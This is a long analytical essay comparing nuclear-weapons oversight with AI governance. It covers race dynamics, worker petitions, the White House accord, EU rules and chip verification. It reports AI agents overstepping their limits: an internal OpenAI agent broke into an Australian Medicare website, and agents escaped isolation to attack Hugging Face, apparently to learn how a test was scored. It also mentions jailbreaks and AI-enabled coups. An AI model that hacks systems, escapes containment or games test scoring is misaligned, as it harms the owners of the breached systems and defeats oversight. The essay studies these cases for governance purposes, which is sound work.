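The executives, however, have less freedom than the comparison implies. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, although he returned within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave. The American government has also intervened. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks in the summer of 2026, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company can also switch off a model that runs on its own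 computers, which gives it more control than anyone has over a missile after launch.

An executive who decides not to release a model has much less power than a President who decides not to launch, because a competitor may release something similar a few weeks later.

### The rival as a reason to hurry

Fear of a German bomb started the Manhattan Project and helped to excuse its lack of review. AI developers similarly worry about each other and about China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if they stopped together. While one company does extra testing, a less careful rival can catch up.

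AI developers themselves say they are under pressure not to slow down. This is decent evidence that the pressure is real, although the claim is also convenient for a company that doesn't want to slow down.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that most scholars reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. Some prefer "technology race". Stafford and colleagues, whose work she discusses, modelled such a race and found that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and that spending on safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Barnhart, also in her review, compares AI with the space race, in which the United States and the Soviet Union competed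 largely for prestige.

AI developers have better grounds than Groves did to fear that a rival will overtake them, so their fear is harder to remove. Germany never came near an industrial bomb programme, and better intelligence could have removed the main reason for haste by 1944. AI developers can use each other's products and see how close the competition is. Better intelligence would not ease their fear if a rival were only three months behind.

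Review is still possible during a rivalry. The American government delayed three leading models in 2026 while competing with China, so officials were evidently willing to lose some time when a model worried them enough.

### From a breach in June to the Prime Minister in September

In June 2026 OpenAI was using an internal AI agent, a model that carries out a task by itself using software tools, to work on a question about medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian government health institute, then broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

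Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister gave to parliament in November at a senator's request:

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent breaks into the Medicare website | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has the incident on record | 12 August | 54 |
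| OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs | 10 September | 83 |
| Government staff notice the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm that the website has a weakness | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office hears about it | 19 September | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach in late September. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also thought staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so had looked for technical people to tell.

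Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. This is the best support for the parallel, because the government depended on the developer to learn what had happened to its own website, much as Roosevelt's advisers depended on a general who kept the only file. Australia's case was not unusual, since OpenAI had by then warned more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents.

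The reasons for the delay were different, though. Groves knew what he was building and hid it on purpose. OpenAI seems not to have known about the Medicare breach for most of the first 54 days. It found the breach by searching the records of billions of past runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Nolan writes that Hugging Face had contained that attack and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests.

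This may be more worrying than concealment. A law can punish a company for hiding an incident, but no law can make it report something it has not noticed. (The last nine days of the delay were the Australian government's own.)

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that it had reported a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours. Australia's Parliament exercised more oversight than Congress did during the war, with a committee questioning a senior executive in public within a month of the government learning of the breach. Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

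### What the dissenters could achieve

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

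The statement had 1,224 signatures a day later. Among the signatories were Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a long commentary on the statement, records endorsements from both OpenAI and Anthropic and quotes a count by company, which used LinkedIn for the number of staff:

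| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and other Google staff | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are hard to interpret because the staff figures are rough and nobody knows what the people who didn't sign think. Although its wording was ambiguous, the Chicago poll of July 1945 is better evidence of opinion because it offered people a choice of answers.

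The 2026 statement was far more successful at being heard than anything the Chicago scientists tried. Szilard's petition never reached Truman, and the Franck Report stayed secret until 1946. The AI employees published their statement at once, with the approval of some of the people they worked for. An employee who resigns can also explain why, whereas Rotblat had to promise to keep his reasons from his colleagues. But speaking out may still carry some risk. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list of signatories from the first day, akrolsmir (2026) counted 267 anonymous signatories out of 1,134.

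The Chicago scientists, however, asked for much more than the signatories of 2026. Szilard wanted Truman not to use the atomic bomb unless Japan had refused published terms, and Truman could simply have agreed. The 2026 signatories asked for tools that nobody has yet invented, and they set no deadline and no limit on what their employers might do in the meantime. thezvi thinks this restraint was wise because it allowed people with very different views of the risk to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, replied that the statement was "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about a bridge the way AI experts disagree about their technology, someone would close the bridge immediately.

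Employees of AI companies also have bargaining power that the Chicago scientists lacked. A strike at the Chicago laboratory in July 1945 would have changed little, because its main work was done, but a tenth of Anthropic's staff could do real damage to the company by leaving. The signatories did not threaten to leave. If AI systems take over the research, as the statement warns, employees' bargaining power will shrink.

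The executives who signed are in a stranger position, because they can already slow down their own companies. They answer that slowing down alone would give the lead to someone less careful. This is a reasonable argument, but it makes a chief executive's signature count for less than a junior researcher's.

By December the government had done little about the pace of AI development. In September the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI wrote to the companies through the New York State Assembly (2026), calling on them to agree "immediately" on a framework for pacing among themselves. This is an odd request for legislators to make of companies they regulate, and it suggests that they do not expect their own laws to slow development. Such an agreement might also break competition law, a problem Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised when he signed the July statement.

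### Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most mental work. It wanted Congress to give the government the power to sign long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to fund them. The Manhattan Project also relied on private companies, as DuPont and other contractors ran its plants.

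Officials have since compared AI efforts to the Manhattan Project, but they have left the frontier developers in private hands. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". That November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up scientific research with AI and government data, in an order that compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The Stargate data centres, which Trump announced at the White House in January 2025, are a private investment led by OpenAI and SoftBank.

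A real state project would have some advantages. Gibbons points out that governments guard nuclear weapons closely, while AI companies profit by distributing models as widely and quickly as they can. A government could keep a dangerous model in a secure building and never sell it. One national project would also end the race between American companies, and an elected President would be in charge of it.

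The main objection is that a state project would put the most capable AI and the power of the state in the same hands. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, asked whether merging the companies would help. They thought the effects on security and the race with China were unclear, but tentatively opposed a merger because it would concentrate power. Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden developed this concern in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Leaders who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do the work of these people, a leader who controlled the systems would not need to persuade anyone. Scarry made a similar argument about a President who can fight a nuclear war without an army.

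In a dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic would not drop its objections to certain uses of its models in autonomous weapons and surveillance. It lost its contract, and the department declared it a "supply chain risk", an action that courts have found unlawful. Whether or not Anthropic was right to refuse, it could do so, and a court could hear the case, because the company did not belong to the government. A merger with the state might remove these options, since the head of a laboratory inside a state project could probably only resign.

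Supporters of a state AI project can rightly answer that a company is hardly a democratic check on an elected government. But the history of the Manhattan Project gives little reason to expect that public ownership would bring public oversight. A state AI project might have better oversight if Congress insisted on it at the start, with a committee as well informed as the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy but less eager for expansion.

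A national project could also provoke the rivals it aims to beat. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which countries deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to attack the infrastructure behind it. A government that announced a race to build the most powerful AI would give its rivals a reason to make that threat.

### How little secrecy protected the lead

One argument for a state AI project is that it could keep secrets better than companies do, and so preserve a lead. The philosopher Toby Ord examined the atomic precedent in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). According to Hatz's summary, Soviet spies undermined the Manhattan Project's security so thoroughly that Ord doubts any AI developer could do much better. He argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close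 behind.

Ord uses this parallel to reject some people's hope that the leading developer can leave most safety research until just before it builds very powerful AI, and then use its lead to do the work carefully. If rivals are only a little way behind, the developer would have almost no time for that work, so the research has to start earlier.

Secrecy was only part of the reason the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, which would be an enormous lead in AI. Spies could steal the designs, but the Soviets still had to find their own uranium and build their own plants. The length of the monopoly is therefore less of a problem for Ord's argument than it may seem. Similarly, an AI developer whose ideas were stolen might keep some of its lead if it had far more compute than anyone else.

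Secrecy among scientists before the war did not achieve much either. Hatz reports that Katja Grace studied Szilard's attempts to persuade physicists not to publish fission research and found that he had limited or ambiguous success. His efforts probably helped make physicists more aware of what their work could lead to and contributed to later censorship.

### Who can check a frontier developer now?

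On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed for the companies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The accord is one page long and voluntary. Each company promises four layers of control:

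- technical controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

Because the accord covers training as well as released products, it at least addresses what went wrong in the Medicare case. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no common method of testing. The companies will meet to agree on the standards themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes Trump describing the approach as "self-policing". The Interim Committee of 1945 had a similar weakness when it sought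 a second opinion from the firms running the plants.

The administration met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date. The auditors' work will show more about the accord than its text does, especially if an auditor finds a problem that is expensive to fix.

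Outside evaluators already test some models before release. The best known are METR, a non-profit organisation in California, and the British government's AI Security Institute. They know the subject well and do not depend on a model's success, but they work by agreement with the developers, who decide how much access to give them. A company can still release a model that an evaluator has reported to be dangerous.

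The European Union has gone much further. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through independent experts, and require a company to withdraw a model from the European market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. However, the Act mostly does not cover models that a company is still developing and has not put on the market, and the agent that broke into the Medicare website was an unreleased model. The Act also does not apply to military uses.

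| Arrangement | Informed? | Independent? | Could it say no? | Does it answer to those affected? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors under the White House accord | They should be, once hired | Partly, since the companies choose them | No | No |
| Outside evaluators | As far as the developer allows | Mostly | No | No |
| American government limits on releases | Partly | Mostly, though it is also a customer | Yes, and it did in 2026 | To American voters, who saw few of the rules |
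| European Commission | It can demand information | Yes | Yes, within the European market | To European voters, indirectly |

American states have also passed laws. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and signs of a coming catastrophe, so it might not have covered the Medicare breach. Illinois requires audits of frontier developers by law, which makes them harder to avoid than audits under a voluntary accord. But auditors mainly find problems, and someone else needs the power to act on them.

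The American government came closest to passing the third test in 2026, when it held up the releases from Anthropic and OpenAI. Nolan reports that it did so with few rules and little transparency, so neither the companies nor the public could easily tell what would lead officials to block or allow a model. The government still had a veto, even if it didn't explain how it used it, and in 1945 only the British had that much power over the bomb from outside the American government. The veto over AI releases also depends heavily on who is President.

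None of these bodies answers to people in most of the countries where an AI agent might do damage. Australia's government is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Such a law could make OpenAI report the next breach to the government sooner, but it would do little to stop the company from running the agent in the United States.

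## Where does the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI break down?

The comparison is weakest on release, because governments keep nuclear weapons away from almost everyone, while AI companies make money by letting as many people as possible use their models. AI also differs from the bomb in who builds it, what people use it for, how easy it is to copy, how obvious its dangers are and whether it can do damage that nobody ordered. Most of these differences make AI harder to oversee than the bomb was, but only two weaken the case for oversight, namely that blocking an AI model can deprive people of something useful and that experts disagree about how much harm AI will do.

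The last two columns of this table are judgements about what each difference means for oversight.

| Nuclear weapons | AI | Need for oversight | Difficulty of oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States built and own them | Companies build it for profit | Greater | Mixed, since the government is an outsider but knows less |
| One use | Many uses | Smaller for most uses | Greater |
| Scarce material that inspectors can count | Weights that anyone who has them can copy | Greater before release | Much greater after release |
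| A few vetted people handle them | Companies sell it to strangers | Greater | Greater |
| Obvious danger since Hiroshima | Disputed danger | Less certain | Greater, because support is harder to win |
| They do nothing until someone uses them | Agents can act outside their instructions | Greater | Greater |

Critics of the nuclear comparison have made some of these points for years. In *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) objected that AI is a general-purpose technology and that private organisations do much of the research.

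*Foreign Affairs* published a broader critique in September 2026. Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, reposted the essay in Russian, and Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* summarises it in Romanian. The essay opens with supporters of the comparison, including Elon Musk, who has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Dario Amodei, who has likened himself to Leo Szilard and recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his staff. It accepts that both technologies are powerful, hard to control and capable of good and harm. But it argues that AI will be harder to govern than the comparison suggests, and that the successes credited to the nuclear system are still disputed.

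### State projects and commercial products

The American government is not the main builder of today's AI systems, so it can't control them through secrecy or direct orders. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), several participants at a meeting on AI policy considered this the most important fact about AI today and complained that Washington's habit of invoking the Manhattan Project obscures it. More than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks attended the meeting, held in Washington on 10 February 2026, to discuss what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age. The Federation, which Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, organised it with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI and helped pay for the event.

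Participants also said that policymakers often do not understand current models well enough to write precise rules for them. In 1945, by contrast, the government employed or paid nearly everyone who understood the bomb. But the difference is smaller than it sounds, because within the government only Groves, his scientists and a few senior officials understood it.

Judged by the four tests, oversight fails in opposite ways in the two cases. The officials who supervised the Manhattan Project were informed about it but not independent of it. American officials today are outside the AI companies but depend on them for information. The AI failure is probably easier to correct, because an uninformed reviewer can hire experts and demand documents, whereas nobody could have made Bush and Conant independent of their own project. The government is not fully independent, though, since it buys AI and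 wants American companies to beat Chinese ones.

Private ownership also makes it easier to sue. Participants at the roundtable suggested that the government should rely partly on existing corporate law and on tort law, which lets injured people seek compensation in court. A company generally lacks the legal immunity that defeated the lawsuit over fallout from the Nevada tests. But lawsuits come after the harm, so they are a poor remedy for anything that kills a great many people.

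AI companies are under pressure to make a profit, which the bomb programme never was. Klyman and Piliero note that ChatGPT gained 100 million users within months of its release in 2022, and the Federation puts current investment in AI data centres at more than 400 billion dollars, compared with less than 50 billion for the Manhattan Project. Companies need a return on that money, so an official who delays a release will face pressure from investors and customers as well as from the company.

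In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, nuclear policy specialists LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than building an international framework. This focus on domestic governance makes sense for the United States and China, whose laws cover most frontier developers. It is less helpful to a country such as Australia, which had to wait for an American company to report a breach.

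### One use and many

The scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 pointed out that it had no known peaceful use. If Truman had taken their advice, no hospital or business would have lost anything. An AI model that could help someone attack a power grid might also help engineers find and repair the grid's weaknesses. A reviewer who blocks the model prevents both uses, so the case for refusing a whole model is weaker than the case for refusing a weapon.

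Some critics think this difference invalidates the comparison. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an article on the website AI Frontiers, argues that basing AI policy on the nuclear precedent is conceptually flawed, chiefly because AI is a general-purpose technology. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* predicts that even artificial general intelligence would follow the path of earlier information technologies, so their history would be a better guide than that of nuclear weapons.

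Nuclear technology as a whole is more like AI than nuclear weapons are, because enrichment plants and reactors also serve both peaceful and military purposes. But an enrichment plant makes one product, enriched uranium, and there are few such plants in the world, whereas hospitals, banks, schools and armies might all use the same AI model at the same time.

A single reviewing body could not keep track of all these uses. Participants in the Federation's roundtable said that models can be "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others, so a general test is a poor way to predict how well a model will do a particular job. They wanted people to specify which system they meant, what it would do and what control humans would keep, instead of discussing "AI" as a single thing. Even within the nuclear forces, they thought using AI to predict when equipment needed maintenance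 was fairly safe, while using it to advise on a launch could be extremely dangerous.

Much of the oversight could therefore come from existing regulators, such as those responsible for medicines or banking. But some dangers don't depend on what a company sells the model for. If someone can use a model to learn how to make a biological weapon, the danger remains even if most customers use it to write emails. A specialised reviewer still makes sense for a short list of dangers like this.

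### Why nobody can take stock of model weights

Nuclear safeguards rely on the fact that stolen plutonium is missing from where it was kept. If someone takes eight kilograms from a plant, a careful enough stocktake will show the loss. A stocktake would not reveal the theft of an AI model's weights, because copying them leaves the original file in place. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no inspector could be sure of having found every copy.

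Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes in a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists that nature was "somewhat kind to humanity". He notes that only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a nuclear weapon, and that physics determines roughly how much of each a bomb needs. The IAEA could therefore set its significant quantities in advance. There is no similar figure for dangerous AI, because a model's abilities depend on its data, design and training as well as on computing power. Some people hope that inspectors could count chips instead.

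In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic. They argue that governments can constrain the process of developing and deploying frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Checking this process is more promising than counting copies. An auditor could find out, for example, whether a company had carried out the safety tests it promised and who had access to the weights. But this only works for developers the auditor knows about, which excludes whoever has the stolen copy.

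Because AI models are easy to copy, oversight is much weaker after release and therefore more important before it. A government that regrets selling a reactor can refuse to supply more fuel, but a company that regrets publishing a model's weights can do almost nothing. If the company instead keeps the weights secret and lets customers use the model over the internet, it can still withdraw the model. Reviewers should therefore treat publishing the weights and offering the model as a service as separate decisions, and demand more evidence for publishing.

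### Surety and strangers

The American armed forces use the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe from accidents, secure against theft and under the control of authorised people. A nuclear weapon should always work if the President orders its use and never work otherwise.

Accidents made the need for this clear. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina. An engineer at Sandia later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. In 1968 the Defense Department required that the chance of an unintended nuclear explosion be no more than one in a million for a weapon in an accident such as a fire or a crash, and no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions.

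Meeting these limits is a hard engineering problem, but several things make it manageable. The United States has only a few thousand warheads, and the government controls all of them. A warhead sits idle nearly all the time. Everyone who handles one has been screened under the Personnel Reliability Program. Despite the program's lapses, Panda considers it a good model for screening people who work with AI in sensitive military jobs.

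An AI product can't meet the same standard because its purpose is to respond to strangers. If a model gave dangerous help in one of every million requests and handled a billion requests a day, it would give dangerous help a thousand times a day. Most of those answers would cause no harm, and even the worst might do far less damage than a nuclear explosion. But a failure rate that is acceptable for a stored weapon could still be unacceptable for a popular product.

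AI safeguards also face a different kind of problem from the coded lock in a warhead, which only has to check whether someone has entered the right numbers. They have to infer from the wording of a request how the user intends to use the answer, and a virology student and a terrorist may ask the same question. The American consultants of 1946 thought a similar task hopeless for inspectors in enrichment plants. Users can also "jailbreak" a model by phrasing a request so that it gets past the safeguards. Two experts quoted by War on the Rocks conclude that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability.

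Parts of nuclear surety do carry over to AI. A company can guard its model weights closely, screen its staff and offer its most dangerous models only to a few customers whose identities it has checked. The tighter these controls are, the more the model resembles a weapon in a vault, and the less money the company is likely to make. If companies will not accept that loss voluntarily, this is an argument for someone else to decide which models they may release widely.

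### Danger that people can see

President Truman announced the atomic bomb after it had destroyed a city. The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that AI has had no comparable moment in which fear turned into political action. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported that advanced models had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. These reports alarmed officials in Washington, but the incidents are remote from most people's lives and have not yet caused large-scale damage. According to the essay, they probably cannot create enough pressure for lasting oversight.

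Panda thinks there may never be an AI equivalent of Hiroshima. AI might instead spread gradually, as electricity and aviation did, and change economies and warfare over decades. If there were a sudden breakthrough, other governments might not learn of it right away. Panda notes that even after American aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, Truman seems to have doubted for years that the Soviets had the bomb.

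*Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford University's centre for international security (CISAC), argues that AI is less like the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack than like a nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through connected systems in complicated and uncertain ways. The comparison is useful because people often exaggerate how obvious the bomb's dangers were. Everyone could see what the blast had done, but the Atomic Energy Commission spent years assuring Americans that fallout from its tests was harmless, and scientists still disagree about nuclear winter. Outsiders did much to expose the danger of fallout, the nuclear danger that most resembles the disputed risks of AI.

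Disagreement about AI weakens the case for drastic measures. A government would need strong evidence to justify banning a model that millions of people want, and if the worst fears are wrong, every month of delay does harm. But disagreement is a poor reason to have no review at all, because testing by people with no stake in the result is one of the few ways to resolve it. A disaster would not necessarily produce good policy either. Governments began serious talks on international control of nuclear weapons within months of Hiroshima, but they failed to reach an agreement.

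### When nobody gives the order

Unlike a nuclear warhead, AI agents can get out of containment on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack computer systems. It had meant to isolate them, but they broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that the attack seemed to be mainly a way of finding out how the test's scoring worked.

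Nuclear weapons have come closer to acting by themselves than people often assume. In another paper for the Federation's roundtable, Austin Long of MIT describes Perimetr, a semi-automatic Soviet command system. Once Soviet officials had switched it on, it could enable a nuclear launch under certain conditions without any further decision by the leadership. But its designers had chosen those conditions in advance, while nobody at OpenAI had planned for an attack on Hugging Face.

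This difference matters because nuclear controls mostly restrict what people can do. Codes and the two-person rule stop someone without authority from using a weapon, and sole authority determines who may give the order. These controls don't help when a system does something harmful that nobody ordered. Oversight of AI agents therefore has to include monitoring their actions, starting in training and testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still inside an experiment, so a review limited to finished products would have come too late.

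Kluth concludes from agents that attack other systems that the AI race resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and a miscalculation can kill both. He thinks the Cold War was different because the superpowers faced the same dilemma repeatedly and learned to restrain each other through deterrence. This makes the Cold War sound calmer than it was, since the submarine officers of October 1962 were not part of a stable arrangement. But he is right that deterrence offers little protection here. The threat of retaliation may restrain a government or a company, but it can't do much about an attack that neither intended.

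### Was the nuclear system a success worth copying?

The *Foreign Affairs* essay also argues that the nuclear system deserves less credit than people who want to copy it usually give it, an objection that would apply even if AI were exactly like the bomb. Few countries have the bomb and none has used it since 1945, but the essay attributes much of this to American pressure, high costs and luck. It notes that China and France did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, and that during the Cuban missile crisis an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons.

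This is mostly persuasive, though the essay undervalues inspection, which allowed Argentina and Brazil to stop their programmes without trusting each other. It also says that Israeli air strikes destroyed the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Syria, but after the 1981 strike Iraq built a much larger secret programme, which inspectors discovered ten years later. The essay concludes that history can be a starting point for governing AI but not a template.

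### What a comparison can do without a close likeness

Hatz accepts nearly all these differences and still thinks the comparison is worth making. Her reply rests on her review of what researchers have done with it. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for articles and policy reports in English, then followed up their reference lists. To be included, a work had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI and had to draw explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She left out works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing international law to particular military uses of AI. The 43 that remained fell into four areas:

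- *The early years of a new technology*, such as Zaidi and Dafoe's study of the Baruch Plan.
- *International security and strategy*, including work on technology races and on deterrence between AI powers.
- *International institutions and agreements*, where the IAEA is a frequent model.
- *Safety regulation within one country*, which draws on the rules for nuclear power stations.

Hatz's main finding is that few of these uses depend on a close likeness between AI and nuclear technology. Some authors use nuclear history as a warning. Boudreaux, for example, concludes from the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Others borrow concepts and adapt them. Stafford and colleagues took the security dilemma, in which each side's search for safety frightens the other, from the nuclear arms race and combined it with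 features of a patent race. Others use the past to widen the range of policies under discussion. Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the 1946 idea of international control, arguing that a proposal on that scale may be necessary again.

On this view, a difference can even make the comparison more useful. If a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software, it is worth finding out why before a government tries it.

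This is a good answer to critics who think that listing the differences settles the matter, but it has two weaknesses. Hatz only included works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, so it is not surprising that they found some. And if similarities and differences both count as lessons, it is hard to imagine a comparison that would be useless. Almost any technology could pass that test, and some might teach more than the bomb does. Hatz herself notes that researchers have shifted their attention from the 1940s to later treaties and inspections, and that the most relevant comparison may change faster than they can publish.

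Her defence also applies better to scholars than to politicians. A scholar who studies the Manhattan Project closely will learn about the petition that never reached Truman and the congressmen who promised to ask no questions, but an official who calls for a Manhattan Project for AI usually means spending a lot of money quickly.

The most reliable lessons for AI are probably those that depend least on physics. Panda observes that some of the worst moments of the nuclear age, including the Cuban missile crisis, came less from the weapon than from misunderstanding, poor communication and badly run organisations. An AI company can have all of these problems too.

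## Could nuclear institutions be adapted to AI?

Parts of the nuclear institutions could be adapted to AI. Inspectors could probably check large, declared data centres at least as well as they check declared nuclear material, if the United States and China both let them in. Neither country has offered to, and proponents of adapting nuclear institutions explain what to inspect much better than they explain why a great power would agree to inspections.

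In 2023 Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues suggested an inspection agency like the IAEA. AI Frontiers reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also pointed to the IAEA as a guide. In 2024 Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager revived the 1946 idea of international control. The researcher Haydn Belfield proposed a treaty in 2025 that would let only countries with adequate AI regulation import advanced chips, and Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" had proposed a similar idea in 2024. Also in 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a system of deterrence by sabotage. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, September 2025) examined whether the United States could make AI research secret by law, as it did with nuclear research.

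| Proposal | What it controls | Who inspects | Who is exempt | What happens on a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection agency | The most capable models | International inspectors | Military projects and the strongest states, if it copies the IAEA | The agency reports it to governments |
| Chip treaty | Advanced chips | An agency that certifies national regulators | Nobody on paper, but a few countries control the supply | The country cannot import more chips |
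| Joint development | The development of the most powerful models | The joint project, as owner | Nobody | Undecided |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Attempts to dominate through AI | Each country's spies | Any country too dangerous to attack | Rivals sabotage the project |
| Secrecy law | Research findings | Government officials | The government and the people it clears | A court order or a prosecution |

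Nuclear history gives three reasons for caution about such plans. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which would have preserved the American lead for years. IAEA inspectors can do their job only because they have nuclear material to count. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five recognised nuclear powers from inspection, and they answer to nobody for their arsenals.

### Counting chips

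Compute is the best candidate for what to count. Sastry and colleagues, as cited by Hatz, argue that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Nvidia dominates the design of advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply.

A rough calculation shows how many chips would matter. California's law on frontier developers covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can in theory do about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. In 100 days (8.64 million seconds) one chip would do:

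4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 operations

A developer would therefore need about 29,000 H100s to cross the threshold in 100 days. Including cooling, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide but not unusual for a data centre.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. The 29,000 are about 0.2 per cent of that, so a 1 per cent error in a worldwide count could miss enough chips for five such training runs. Chips have serial numbers and, unlike plutonium, don't leave residue in pipes, so inspectors should be able to count declared chips more accurately than they measure plutonium. Undeclared chips are a harder problem. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with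 a central estimate of 140,000.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, because the same chip can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested a method in 2023:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a short fingerprint of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of every large training run.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check that their fingerprints match a declared run, and repeat small parts of the run to confirm that the record is honest.
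4. Governments track sales of new chips so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.

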